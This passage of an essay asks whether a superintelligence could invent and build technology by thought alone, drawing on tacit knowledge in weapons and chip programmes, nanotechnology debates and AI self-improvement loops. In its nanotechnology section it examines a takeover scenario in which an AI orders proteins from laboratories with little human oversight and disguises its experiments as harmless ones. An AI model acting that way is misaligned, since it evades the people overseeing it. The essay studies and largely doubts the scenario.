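None of the later programmes was faster than the first. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Stalin gave the work enormous priority. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff his design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times more. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos during the war. In 1944 it planned a post-war atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people,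 not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

The comparison is far from a controlled experiment. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and Britain had less money for producing fissile material and struggled to get skilled staff released from other parts of government. Without the American example, both countries might have taken much longer. MacKenzie says the Soviet team's information gave it the confidence to try fewer approaches at once, and the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked. So the later programmes probably avoided many dead ends and failures, but they still had to build the industry.

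People can reach a design on paper with far fewer resources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment", which the Livermore laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. Livermore gave three young physicists with no weapons experience only unclassified information, to see whether they could produce a credible design. They did, but they never had to make any of the materials. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis's list of what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb includes not just scientists but also processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

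### Skills that nobody wrote down

Even with the money and the factories, a builder may lack skills that the documents leave out. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe such skills. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can. If people simply haven't written something down, they could still do so for an AI, but if nobody can put it into words, the AI would have to acquire it some other way.

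The best-known study concerns the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported finding nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Builders twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

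Some of the obstacles were very ordinary. In one that Collins describes in Physics Today's *Q&A*, a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders also took care over things that didn't matter. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves it thought necessary, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

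The failure was due partly to secrecy, not only to tacit knowledge. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first. But even completely open experts could not have explained everything, because they didn't fully understand the device. One of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

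In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports a longer delay. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. Western scientists successfully repeated the measurements only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

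MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if bomb designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died, and anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of the craft. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In the 1990s American designers still insisted that computer programs with up to a million lines of code had not replaced human judgement. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained.

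MacKenzie admits that the designers had a motive for saying this, because some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. He also accepts that the successful first tests abroad are evidence against a strong version of the argument. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. These failures don't show that the documents were inadequate, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

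In the 2000s the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The responsible agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Government auditors found that the resulting problems added about $70 million to a programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original makers had not recognised. Better records might not have helped much, since the makers would not have known to mention the impurity.

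### Could a machine learn the missing skills?

One objection to the argument from tacit knowledge is that people can write much of it down if they try. Collins can now explain the problem with the capacitor in two sentences. He also describes a later article on the TEA laser that included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. A camera and sensors could record much more than any article, including details that the expert doesn't notice.

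Another objection is that a capable builder may rediscover the skill. Collins accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. One British and one French laboratory built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. The Fogbank engineers also recovered what their agency had lost, though they needed time and laboratories.

How fast a machine could rediscover such skills depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose a device has twenty undocumented details, each with two options, and works only if all twenty are right. If the only test is whether the finished device works, a builder might have to try up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the builder can check each detail separately, twenty tests are enough. Understanding how the device works can make separate checks possible. A physicist who suspects that inductance matters can measure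 it in each part of the circuit instead of building a million lasers. A member of the Canadian laboratory did something like this when he realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought unimportant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. A very good reasoner might see it sooner, but would still need to examine a real laser.

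Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge is harder for machines to acquire. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins thinks an important part of this knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals, and that people, unlike machines, can draw on it because they live in that society. This might matter a great deal for an AI that has to manage a workforce or persuade a regulator, though it matters less for a laser, which will work for any builder who keeps the wire short enough.

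### Why a chip factory is hard to copy

Advanced chipmaking is a good present-day test, because companies in friendly countries can buy nearly everything they need except experience. Textbooks, patents and conference papers explain how transistors work and how factories make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and it has sold them to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC still makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

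Small differences in skill matter because an advanced chip goes through something like a thousand steps. If each step independently succeeds 99.9% of the time, the share of chips that work is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the share rises to 90%. Real defects are not independent, but the calculation shows why two factories with the same machines can have very different costs. Knowing what each step does is not enough, because the staff also have to find out why a step fails one time in a thousand.

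Even Intel, an experienced chipmaker, postponed its 10-nanometre chips in July 2015 to the second half of 2017, and did not ship them in volume until 2019. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, engineers reproduce a successful factory in as much detail as possible, including things that may not matter. This lets the company transfer knowledge that nobody has fully worked out, but a newcomer without a successful factory to copy can't do the same.

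The Japanese company Rapidus shows how long a newcomer can take to bring an advanced chip into production, even with a lot of help. IBM demonstrated a 2-nanometre chip in 2021. Rapidus, founded the following year, licensed the technology, sent engineers to IBM to learn it, received large government subsidies and bought ASML's machines. It made its first prototype transistors in 2025 and planned to begin mass production in 2027, five years after its founding and about two years after TSMC.

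In May 2020, TSMC announced a factory in Arizona that would make chips with a process it already understood. Volume production began there in late 2024. TSMC had to bring experienced technicians from Taiwan because too few local workers could install the equipment. Most of those four and a half years went on construction and installation, so better knowledge of chipmaking alone would have saved little time. This example doesn't show how quickly the industry could build many more such factories.

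Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines. It still made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, about four years after TSMC did. One of its chief executives, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior researcher at TSMC. His skill and SMIC's ingenuity partly made up for the missing equipment, but the older machines need more steps to produce the same pattern, which raises costs.

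AI could probably speed up the learning, since chip factories record huge amounts of data and AI can look for patterns across thousands of steps. But an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory. If the effect of a change appears only in the finished chip, engineers can complete about four successive rounds of changes a year. They avoid some of this delay by testing partly finished wafers, and a better reasoner could presumably choose more informative tests.

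### Inventions that came late

People have also often had the materials for an invention long before anyone made it. The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* calls such inventions "ideas behind their time", a phrase from the economist Alex Tabarrok. By contrast, the telegraph soon followed the theory of electromagnetism, and Charles Babbage's computer had to wait for better technology.

*Think Twice* uses late inventions to argue that a sufficiently clever person could have moved civilisation forward much sooner. Its first example is the hot-air balloon, for which it says the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the necessary technology, yet nobody flew in one until 1783. By then, people in China had been sending up small paper lanterns on the same principle for well over a thousand years. Joseph-Michel and Jacques-Étienne Montgolfier, sons of a successful paper manufacturer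 (Lemelson-MIT, *Joseph-Michel and Jacques-Étienne Montgolfier*), began serious experiments in late 1782 and had a balloon carrying people within a year. They didn't understand how it worked, and thought the lift came from smoke or from a special gas in the smoke.

Their quick success suggests that an idea had been missing, or at least that few people had seriously tried it. But cloth may also have been a problem, because a balloon of 1,000 cubic metres needs nearly 500 square metres of light, fairly airtight material, which would have been extremely expensive before weaving improved in the eighteenth century. There was also little practical demand for balloons. After the first excitement, people used them mainly for spectacle, with some military observation and atmospheric research.

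Vaccination is a stronger example of a missing idea, although *Think Twice* tells the story badly. It dates the same Indian text on smallpox inoculation to both the eighth century AD and about 750 BC, and uses the earlier date to claim a delay of more than 2,500 years. It also suggests that doctors may have needed to know about cells first, but Edward Jenner didn't need that knowledge in 1796. He knew that milkmaids who had caught cowpox seemed to be safe from smallpox, and he tested the idea by infecting a boy with cowpox and then exposing him to smallpox. The demand was enormous, and he needed only a blade and an infected cow. A more perceptive doctor in a region with cowpox could probably have done this centuries earlier and prevented a huge number of deaths, but would still have had to run the test.

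The reason lenses didn't lead to telescopes sooner probably changed over time. The polished crystal from the Assyrian palace of Nimrud is at least 2,700 years old, spectacles appeared in Italy in the 1280s, and Dutch spectacle-makers produced the first known telescopes in 1608. Before spectacles, there was little demand for good lenses in large numbers, so there was no trade of skilled lens grinders. After that trade developed, the telescope still took another three centuries, which may have been because lenses were poor or because nobody had thought of combining two of them in the right way.

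The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, doesn't fit the argument so well. It had at least 30 bronze gears and showed the positions of the Sun and Moon, and probably those of the five known planets. No surviving machine matches its complexity until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, more than 1,400 years later. *Think Twice* suggests that the reason may be a lack of ingenuity, or that no civilisation was large and stable enough. But a lack of ingenuity can't be the whole explanation, because the Greeks had already thought of the machine and built it. More likely, only a few wealthy people wanted such devices, so few craftsmen knew how to make them and the skill died out. Medieval clockmakers, by contrast, had steady work from churches and towns. If this is right, the mechanism is better evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim about lost skills than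 for the power of thought.

### From clever people to a far better reasoner

Nobody knows what proportion of inventions needed only an idea, because nobody has a representative sample. Historians can tell that an invention could have been made earlier only after someone has made it. There may be hundreds of devices that we could build today from existing parts if we thought of them, or hardly any. Difficult projects, by contrast, are overrepresented in the record, because a factory that takes years and costs billions leaves far more documents than a design that works at the first attempt.

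The Soviet and British designers were about as intelligent as the Americans, so these cases also can't show how many experiments a much better reasoner would have needed. They do show that three to five years was a short time to build a nuclear industry with the tools of the 1940s, even for governments that gave it high priority. A superintelligence with the same tools would have had to move the same concrete and steel for each plant it chose to build.

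It might have needed fewer plants, or achieved its goal in a way that needed none. People in 1700 could not have built an aeroplane, because they had no engine light and powerful enough, and developing one took two more centuries of progress in metals, fuels and machine tools. They might well have built a balloon in a year or two with cloth, paper and a fire. But a balloon can't fly against the wind, so it can't replace an aeroplane for reaching a particular city. Supporters of molecular manufacturing hope to find a similar shortcut for production, with machines that build products atom by atom.

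## Could a complete design make building trivial?

An electronics engineer can email a drawing of a circuit board to a factory and receive the finished board within a week or two. It often works the first time. The factory can make almost any board its customers describe, so she doesn't need to know how it etches copper, and a complete design is most of her work. People who hope for molecular manufacturing expect design to become most of the work of making nearly everything. In the strongest version of their claim, somebody builds one machine that can make any object from instructions, including a copy of itself. Copies soon become plentiful, and after that only designs are scarce. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at designs, so Kelly's objection would be much weaker.

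### Machines that build whatever the instructions describe

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, and he wanted to know how a machine could make something equally complicated. It could follow a complete description of itself, but then the description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. His "universal constructor" has a tape and three parts:

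1. A builder reads the tape and makes whatever it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the other two in turn and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes all three parts of the machine, the machine builds a complete copy of itself, including the tape. If the tape also describes another product, such as a toaster, the machine makes one with every copy. Cells reproduce in much the same way. Their ribosomes read genetic instructions to build proteins, while other molecules copy the DNA.

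Von Neumann's machine is universal only within its surroundings. In one version it floats among an endless supply of ready-made parts. In a more rigorous version it occupies a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and builds by changing those states. Nothing on the grid jams, breaks or runs out. Von Neumann admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. His proof therefore shows that a self-copying general builder is logically consistent, but not that anyone can make one out of atoms.

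The ribosome is a real builder that follows instructions, though a much less general one. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a human ribosome joins about two amino acids a second, while a tabletop laboratory machine takes two and a half minutes to join one. At those speeds, a protein of 300 amino acids takes a ribosome two and a half minutes and the laboratory machine more than twelve hours. Biologists can give cells the gene for a new protein and let the ribosomes make it, so for many proteins the sequence is a design that existing tools can build. But ribosomes work in water and can join only about twenty kinds of amino acid. They also build useless proteins as readily as useful ones, so somebody still has to find out what a new protein does.

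### Deutsch's thesis

The physicist David Deutsch claims more generally that if the laws of physics permit something, the only thing that can make it technologically impossible is "not knowing how" (quoted in Works in Progress). In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that if nobody could ever bring about some physical change, however much they knew, that limit would itself be a regularity of nature, and so a law of physics. Anything that no law forbids must therefore be achievable with the right knowledge.

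The argument is persuasive if people have as much time and as many resources as they need, but it doesn't show how quickly they would succeed. A probe could reach the nearest star without breaking the laws of physics, but even a perfect design would not get it there in less than four years. Similarly, someone could accept Deutsch's whole thesis and still expect a cure for ageing to take a century. His "knowing how" also includes knowing how to make the tools that make the tools, along with the tacit knowledge that chipmakers and laser builders acquire by practice. Deutsch thinks that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses, partly through experiments, and he lists evidence alongside matter and energy as a requirement for progress.

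### Drexler's assembler and design-ahead

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), proposed a physical counterpart of von Neumann's machine, which he called an assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces his description. A tape directs an arm about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, which presses each one into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the unfinished product. Drexler compared the assembler's speed to that of a fast enzyme, which can process almost a million molecules a second. An assembler of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second could copy itself in about 17 minutes. In another passage quoted in the 2004 book, Drexler says that some possible objects would be beyond the assembler's ability to build.

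A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything large. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one arm would need about 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Drexler's 1992 factory design, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes, instead uses vast numbers of tiny machines to make small parts and a series of larger machines to join them. The factory would have ten stages and produce a one-kilogram object in about an hour.

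Drexler argued that engineers could use known physics to design and simulate such factories and their products before anyone could build them, and have the plans ready when the first assembler arrived. He called this design-ahead. Normally people invent a tool and then spend years working out what to do with it, but design-ahead lets them do that work while they are still developing the tool. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a later engineering paper, claims that people could already design a factory and many of its products, so the factory might follow "quite soon" after the first small fabricator.

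Freitas and Merkle add that a design would bring the first assembler closer. If engineers know what they want to build, they can ask which simpler machine could build it, then which still simpler machine could build that one, until they reach something that existing instruments can make. Critics could also point out which components of a first design are infeasible, and the designers could then look for a way to do without them. Without a design, researchers tend to choose whichever next step looks interesting and fundable, which may not lead to an assembler.

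An obvious objection is that a design can't speed anything up while nobody is able to build it. Freitas and Merkle answer with examples from history:

- Robert Goddard published a paper in 1919 describing how a rocket could send a small payload to the Moon, and they think that a lunar programme could have begun decades before the 1960s.
- Charles Babbage had detailed plans for a general-purpose mechanical computer by 1834. Nobody built it, but in 1991 historians completed one of his simpler calculating machines, and it worked.
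- Konrad Zuse's programmable computer of 1941 used about 2,600 electromechanical relays. Telegraph engineers knew relays well by the 1850s, so a similar machine might have been possible ninety years earlier.

The relay computer is the best of these examples because it needed mainly an idea and some existing parts. Goddard's paper settled much less, since Apollo still took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the landing and employed about 400,000 people at its peak. The Babbage example supports both sides. London's Science Museum started its project in 1985 with drawings nearly 140 years old, and its engineers still had to correct several mistakes in them and spend months dealing with jams. But a committee that considered Babbage's computer in 1878 declined to recommend building it partly because the design was incomplete and nobody could estimate the cost, so a better design might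 well have persuaded them.

Early forecasts for the assembler have not done well. Drexler expected the breakthrough in twenty years, "give or take a decade or two", according to Compute!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987), so the latest date in his range is 2027. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought one to two decades was plausible, and most estimates they had seen ranged from one to four decades. By 2024 there was still no assembler, although Drexler had published his technical designs in 1992. This doesn't prove that the designs were useless, because few people tried to carry them out. The United States launched a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, but Works in Progress reports that the initiative soon defined the field by size alone, so makers of fine powders and coatings also qualified for its funding.

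### The two-week revolution

Some of the people who discussed design-ahead concluded that if the plans were ready and the first assembler could copy itself, its owners might transform the world within about two weeks. Ted Kaehler, a programmer who had worked on Smalltalk at Xerox, discussed this "two-week revolution" in B. C. Crandall's collection *Nanotechnology* (1996). The complications include bugs in designs that nobody had ever run and the time people would need to learn to use the new machines.

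Copying the assemblers would fit easily into two weeks. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 online supplement, suggests that Drexler's machines could double in number every hour. If the first one weighed a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, 60 doublings would produce a tonne of them in two and a half days, leaving eleven days for everything else.

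Learning from production is harder to speed up. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. The factories improved because people noticed problems and changed how they worked between one aeroplane and the next. If assemblers followed the same rule, 60 doublings in two and a half days would reduce the effort to less than two millionths of its starting level. But their owners would learn little more from a trillion identical assemblers made overnight than from a few, unless somebody examined them and altered the design.

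Suppose a new product has 1,000 kinds of part, and each has a 99% chance of being right. About ten will be wrong. If engineers can find and fix one bug a day, the product will work after ten days, and the two-week revolution is just about possible. If each bug takes a month, because the parts are too small to see or the bug appears only after long use, the product will take ten months.

Software shows that design-ahead can work when people know exactly how the builder behaves. In 1975 Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair, a computer neither of them had used. They tested it on a larger computer that imitated the Altair's Intel processor, and it ran when Allen loaded it into a real Altair. The imitation was good enough because Intel had published what each of the processor's instructions did.

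Computer chips are a less encouraging case, though their designers also have excellent simulators and detailed rules from the factory. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom chip projects produced a working chip at the first attempt. The most common cause of failure was a logic error, which a better reasoner could have caught without making anything. But it could not catch a fault that depended on an unknown property of the factory. The owners of the first assembler would probably face many such faults, since nobody would have measured how often its arm slipped or which molecules stuck to it.

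### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Chemists had doubted from early on that the arm could work. Garfinkel (1990) published a critique of nanotechnology in *Whole Earth Review*, with replies from Drexler and an introduction by Kevin Kelly, who wrote *Thinkism* eighteen years later. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. But in testimony to Congress in 1999, which Zyvex Labs quotes, he predicted that nanotechnology would affect people's lives at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and synthetic polymers combined.

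In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two objections to the assembler. The "fat fingers" objection was that the machine would have to control all the atoms near the reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and there isn't room for that many manipulators because they are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom that bonds to a manipulator may not come off.

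Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, yet they reliably put molecules together by holding them in the right positions. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, so a machine like an enzyme could make only the kinds of things that living cells make, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, pressing reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together isn't enough to make them react in the way one wants.

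Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes exist. But ribosomes are not evidence that the dry, mechanical chemistry his factories need would work. Smalley's claim about the limits of enzymes also turned out to be too strong. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech altered a bacterial protein until it could join carbon to silicon, which no known living thing does. They did this by making and testing mutants over several rounds.

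Freitas and Merkle later tried to settle the matter in practice with a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration. titotal, the computational physicist who examined Yudkowsky's claim about falling apples, has written an account of the group's work. One of the group's first goals was to use a tiny tip to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five and one containing silicon failed every time, because the carbon atoms came away with the tip, which is Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. A more advanced simulation found that the germanium tip always worked. titotal doubts the second result, and only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

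The experiment never took place. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to try it, and his team began work in 2008. After ten months they had only a few poor images of the diamond surface. Whenever the end of the probe lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample to repair it, then bring it back. They switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and flipped atoms on its surface back and forth by mechanical force alone. The years of calculation about tips had concentrated on the chemistry, but the team could not see the diamond surface well enough to begin.

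Researchers can now place individual atoms very precisely in some situations. Physicists in Australia have put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon to make experimental quantum computers, and chemists have built a molecule with an arm that picks up a smaller molecule, moves it and lets it go. Biologists can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had used a probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional object from atoms, and as of late 2026 no laboratory appears to have announced a working assembler.

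### Ordering the first builder by mail

Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could get round this by starting with proteins. In the scenario Kelly mocked, an AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them to make better tools. Drexler had suggested the same general route, pointing out that people used hands of flesh and bone to build machines of wood and steel. He expected protein machines to build tougher machines in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI does this very quickly and with little human help. His conclusion depends on several assumptions.

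| Assumption | Does it need trial and error? |
|---|---|
| The AI can design proteins that fold as it intends | Some. Programs are now good at this, but laboratories still make and test many designs |
| Laboratories make the proteins, and nobody stops the work | Not in the scientific sense. This depends on people and rules |
| The proteins work together as a machine | Probably a lot |
| That machine can build another out of stronger materials | Almost certainly. Nobody has done anything like it |
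| The new machine can take instructions, find energy and copy itself | Almost certainly |
| When a step fails, the AI learns why | Yes. Somebody has to measure the failure and report it |

The number of attempts matters more than the number of assumptions. Suppose the route has five stages, and each attempt at a stage takes three weeks to order, make and test. If every stage works the first time, the AI has its builder after 15 weeks. Three attempts at each stage would take 45 weeks, and twenty would take nearly six years. Testing many designs in each round would reduce the number of rounds, if enough laboratories cooperated.

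titotal doubts that the protein stage would help much with the later ones. A protein machine is soft and always in motion, so it might be worse at holding a reactive tip steady than the computer-controlled microscopes that physicists already have. It would also do nothing to stop two tips from sticking together. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research Drexler's factories are at least sixty years away, if they are possible. An advanced AI would speed up the research, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and building a robotic laboratory to replace them would be a huge project in itself. One reader complained that titotal's discussion of AI assumes no intelligence explosion over the next decade, which leaves out the case that worries Yudkowsky. Another, who runs a molecular nanotechnology company, agreed with titotal and expected years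 of laboratory work "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

The blog post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes the case against the scenario more directly. Its author grants that an AI might learn from far less data than people do, but not from none, and thinks that nobody yet knows enough about tiny machines to design a self-copying one that works at the first attempt. The post answers four replies:

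- Engineers do build complicated circuit boards that work the first time. They can do so because they buy chips whose behaviour the makers have measured very thoroughly, and there are no such components for nanomachines.
- The AI could simulate everything. The post makes the same objection as titotal, that exact calculations would be far too large.
- Biology already provides self-copying machines. The AI would still have to make cells communicate with one another and with it, which would take a great deal of research.
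- The AI could hide its experiments inside harmless-looking ones. But most of what it needs to learn is specific to nanomachines, and unrelated experiments would not reveal it.

Yudkowsky replied that people had used the same style of argument in 2008 to tell him that a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He had thought folding was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for proteins chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold, which was nothing like a superintelligence, then did something harder by predicting the shapes of natural proteins.

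He was right about folding, and so was Drexler before him. In 1986, Drexler distinguished the scientist's task of predicting how natural proteins fold from the engineer's task of designing proteins that fold predictably, and he expected the engineer's task to be easier. In 2003, seventeen years before AlphaFold's success, David Baker's group designed a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. They made it in the laboratory, and its shape closely matched the design.

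But AlphaFold needed the archive of measured protein structures. Nobody has made any diamond machines, so no such archive exists for them. AlphaFold's success therefore shows that a program can extract much more from existing data than most experts expect, but it is weak evidence about a subject with hardly any data.

One reader of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* offered another defence of Yudkowsky, arguing that people need constant feedback from the world largely because they make so many mistakes, and that a mind with a very low error rate could go much further between experiments. The survey of computer chips gives this some support. The same reader said that a good design can allow for what its designers don't know, as when engineers make a bridge stronger than necessary, and quoted a later book by Drexler in support. In that passage,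 Drexler explains that engineers look up the strength of a particular steel in a table, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than calculate it from the laws of physics. Bridges are thus a good example of design from incomplete theory, but their engineers rely on steel that somebody has already tested. An AI designing a new kind of nanomachine would first have to do many of the equivalent tests itself.

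In the more recent *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tiny self-copying factories are possible because algae already are such factories. Algae are solar-powered and a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and a population of them can double in less than a day. Evolution has also missed many good designs, because it can only make changes that are useful at once. A molecular arm that is no use until it is complete would probably never evolve, but an engineer could design it whole. Proteins also mostly hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, which leaves plenty of room for stronger machines. They conclude that inventing such machines is mostly a problem for thought and that the testing need not take very long.

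The first part of this argument is convincing, because living things are good evidence that tiny factories are possible and there is no reason to think evolution found the best ones. But evolution's failure to build a diamond arm doesn't show how many prototypes an engineer would need. The claim that testing would be short is the weakest step. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "best guess" and give no estimate. They also say that the first idea for a very new and complicated design is almost certain to have problems somewhere, which suggests a fair amount of testing. They add that their book's main argument, that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

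### What the first builder would and would not change

The claim that design is nearly all of the work is roughly true today for products that existing machines can already make, such as circuit boards and many proteins. Better designs could reach people quickly in those fields. Everything else would need a general-purpose builder, which doesn't exist yet, so the bottleneck is building the first one. Design-ahead doesn't shorten that stage very much. If the first assembler takes ten years and the revolution then takes two weeks, the whole process takes ten years and two weeks.

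It is very uncertain how long the first stage would take with a superintelligence in charge. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, an earlier book by Freitas, predicts that the first simple assembler will almost certainly be a large device rather than a microscopic one. If so, it would start as another laboratory instrument, and its makers would have problems like Moriarty's with samples and probes. A superintelligence might solve those problems in far fewer attempts than a university group with limited money, and an AI with good robots could work day and night. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* predicts that an AI will need help from first-rate human laboratories for at least several more years, but accepts that robots or more flexible factories could eventually change this. The first stage could conceivably take months if each attempt is quick and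 reveals a lot, but finishing it in a few days would require nearly every untested step to work the first time.

A finished assembler would mainly make building easier, and some facts would still have to be discovered. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond-like sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across that stores oxygen under enormous pressure. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes his calculations that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for hours. A working nanofactory might make a dose in an afternoon. But the spheres would still need long clinical trials, because nobody designed the human body and we have no record of how it responds to trillions of them over twenty years.

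## Can AI systems improve themselves without new hardware?

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs. To test a new training method, a researcher writes the code, trains a model with it and compares that model with one trained the old way. AI research is therefore the field that comes closest to being able to advance by thinking alone. But the experiments occupy expensive chips, sometimes for months, and new chips take years to arrive. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, all the progress would have to come from better algorithms, data and code on existing chips.

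*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, now takes one seven-hundredth of the computing it took in 2019. Software improvements, mostly made by human researchers, reduced the computing needed by about 2.5-fold a year.

### How the software loop works

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

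1. A company has AI systems that can do AI research as well as its human staff, and it runs many copies of them.
2. The copies find a better algorithm, for example one that gives the same answers with half the computation.
3. The company installs the algorithm on its existing chips, which can now run twice as many copies.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be ten times too high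 or too low. It assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than present systems, and that OpenAI would leave none for its customers.

Chan and colleagues list four obstacles that could slow or stop the self-improvement loop. Good ideas become harder to find. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

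### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop overcomes the first friction depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the research workforce. If *r* is 1, the larger workforce produces the next doubling in the same time as the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes more.

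In the usual model, software quality *A* grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

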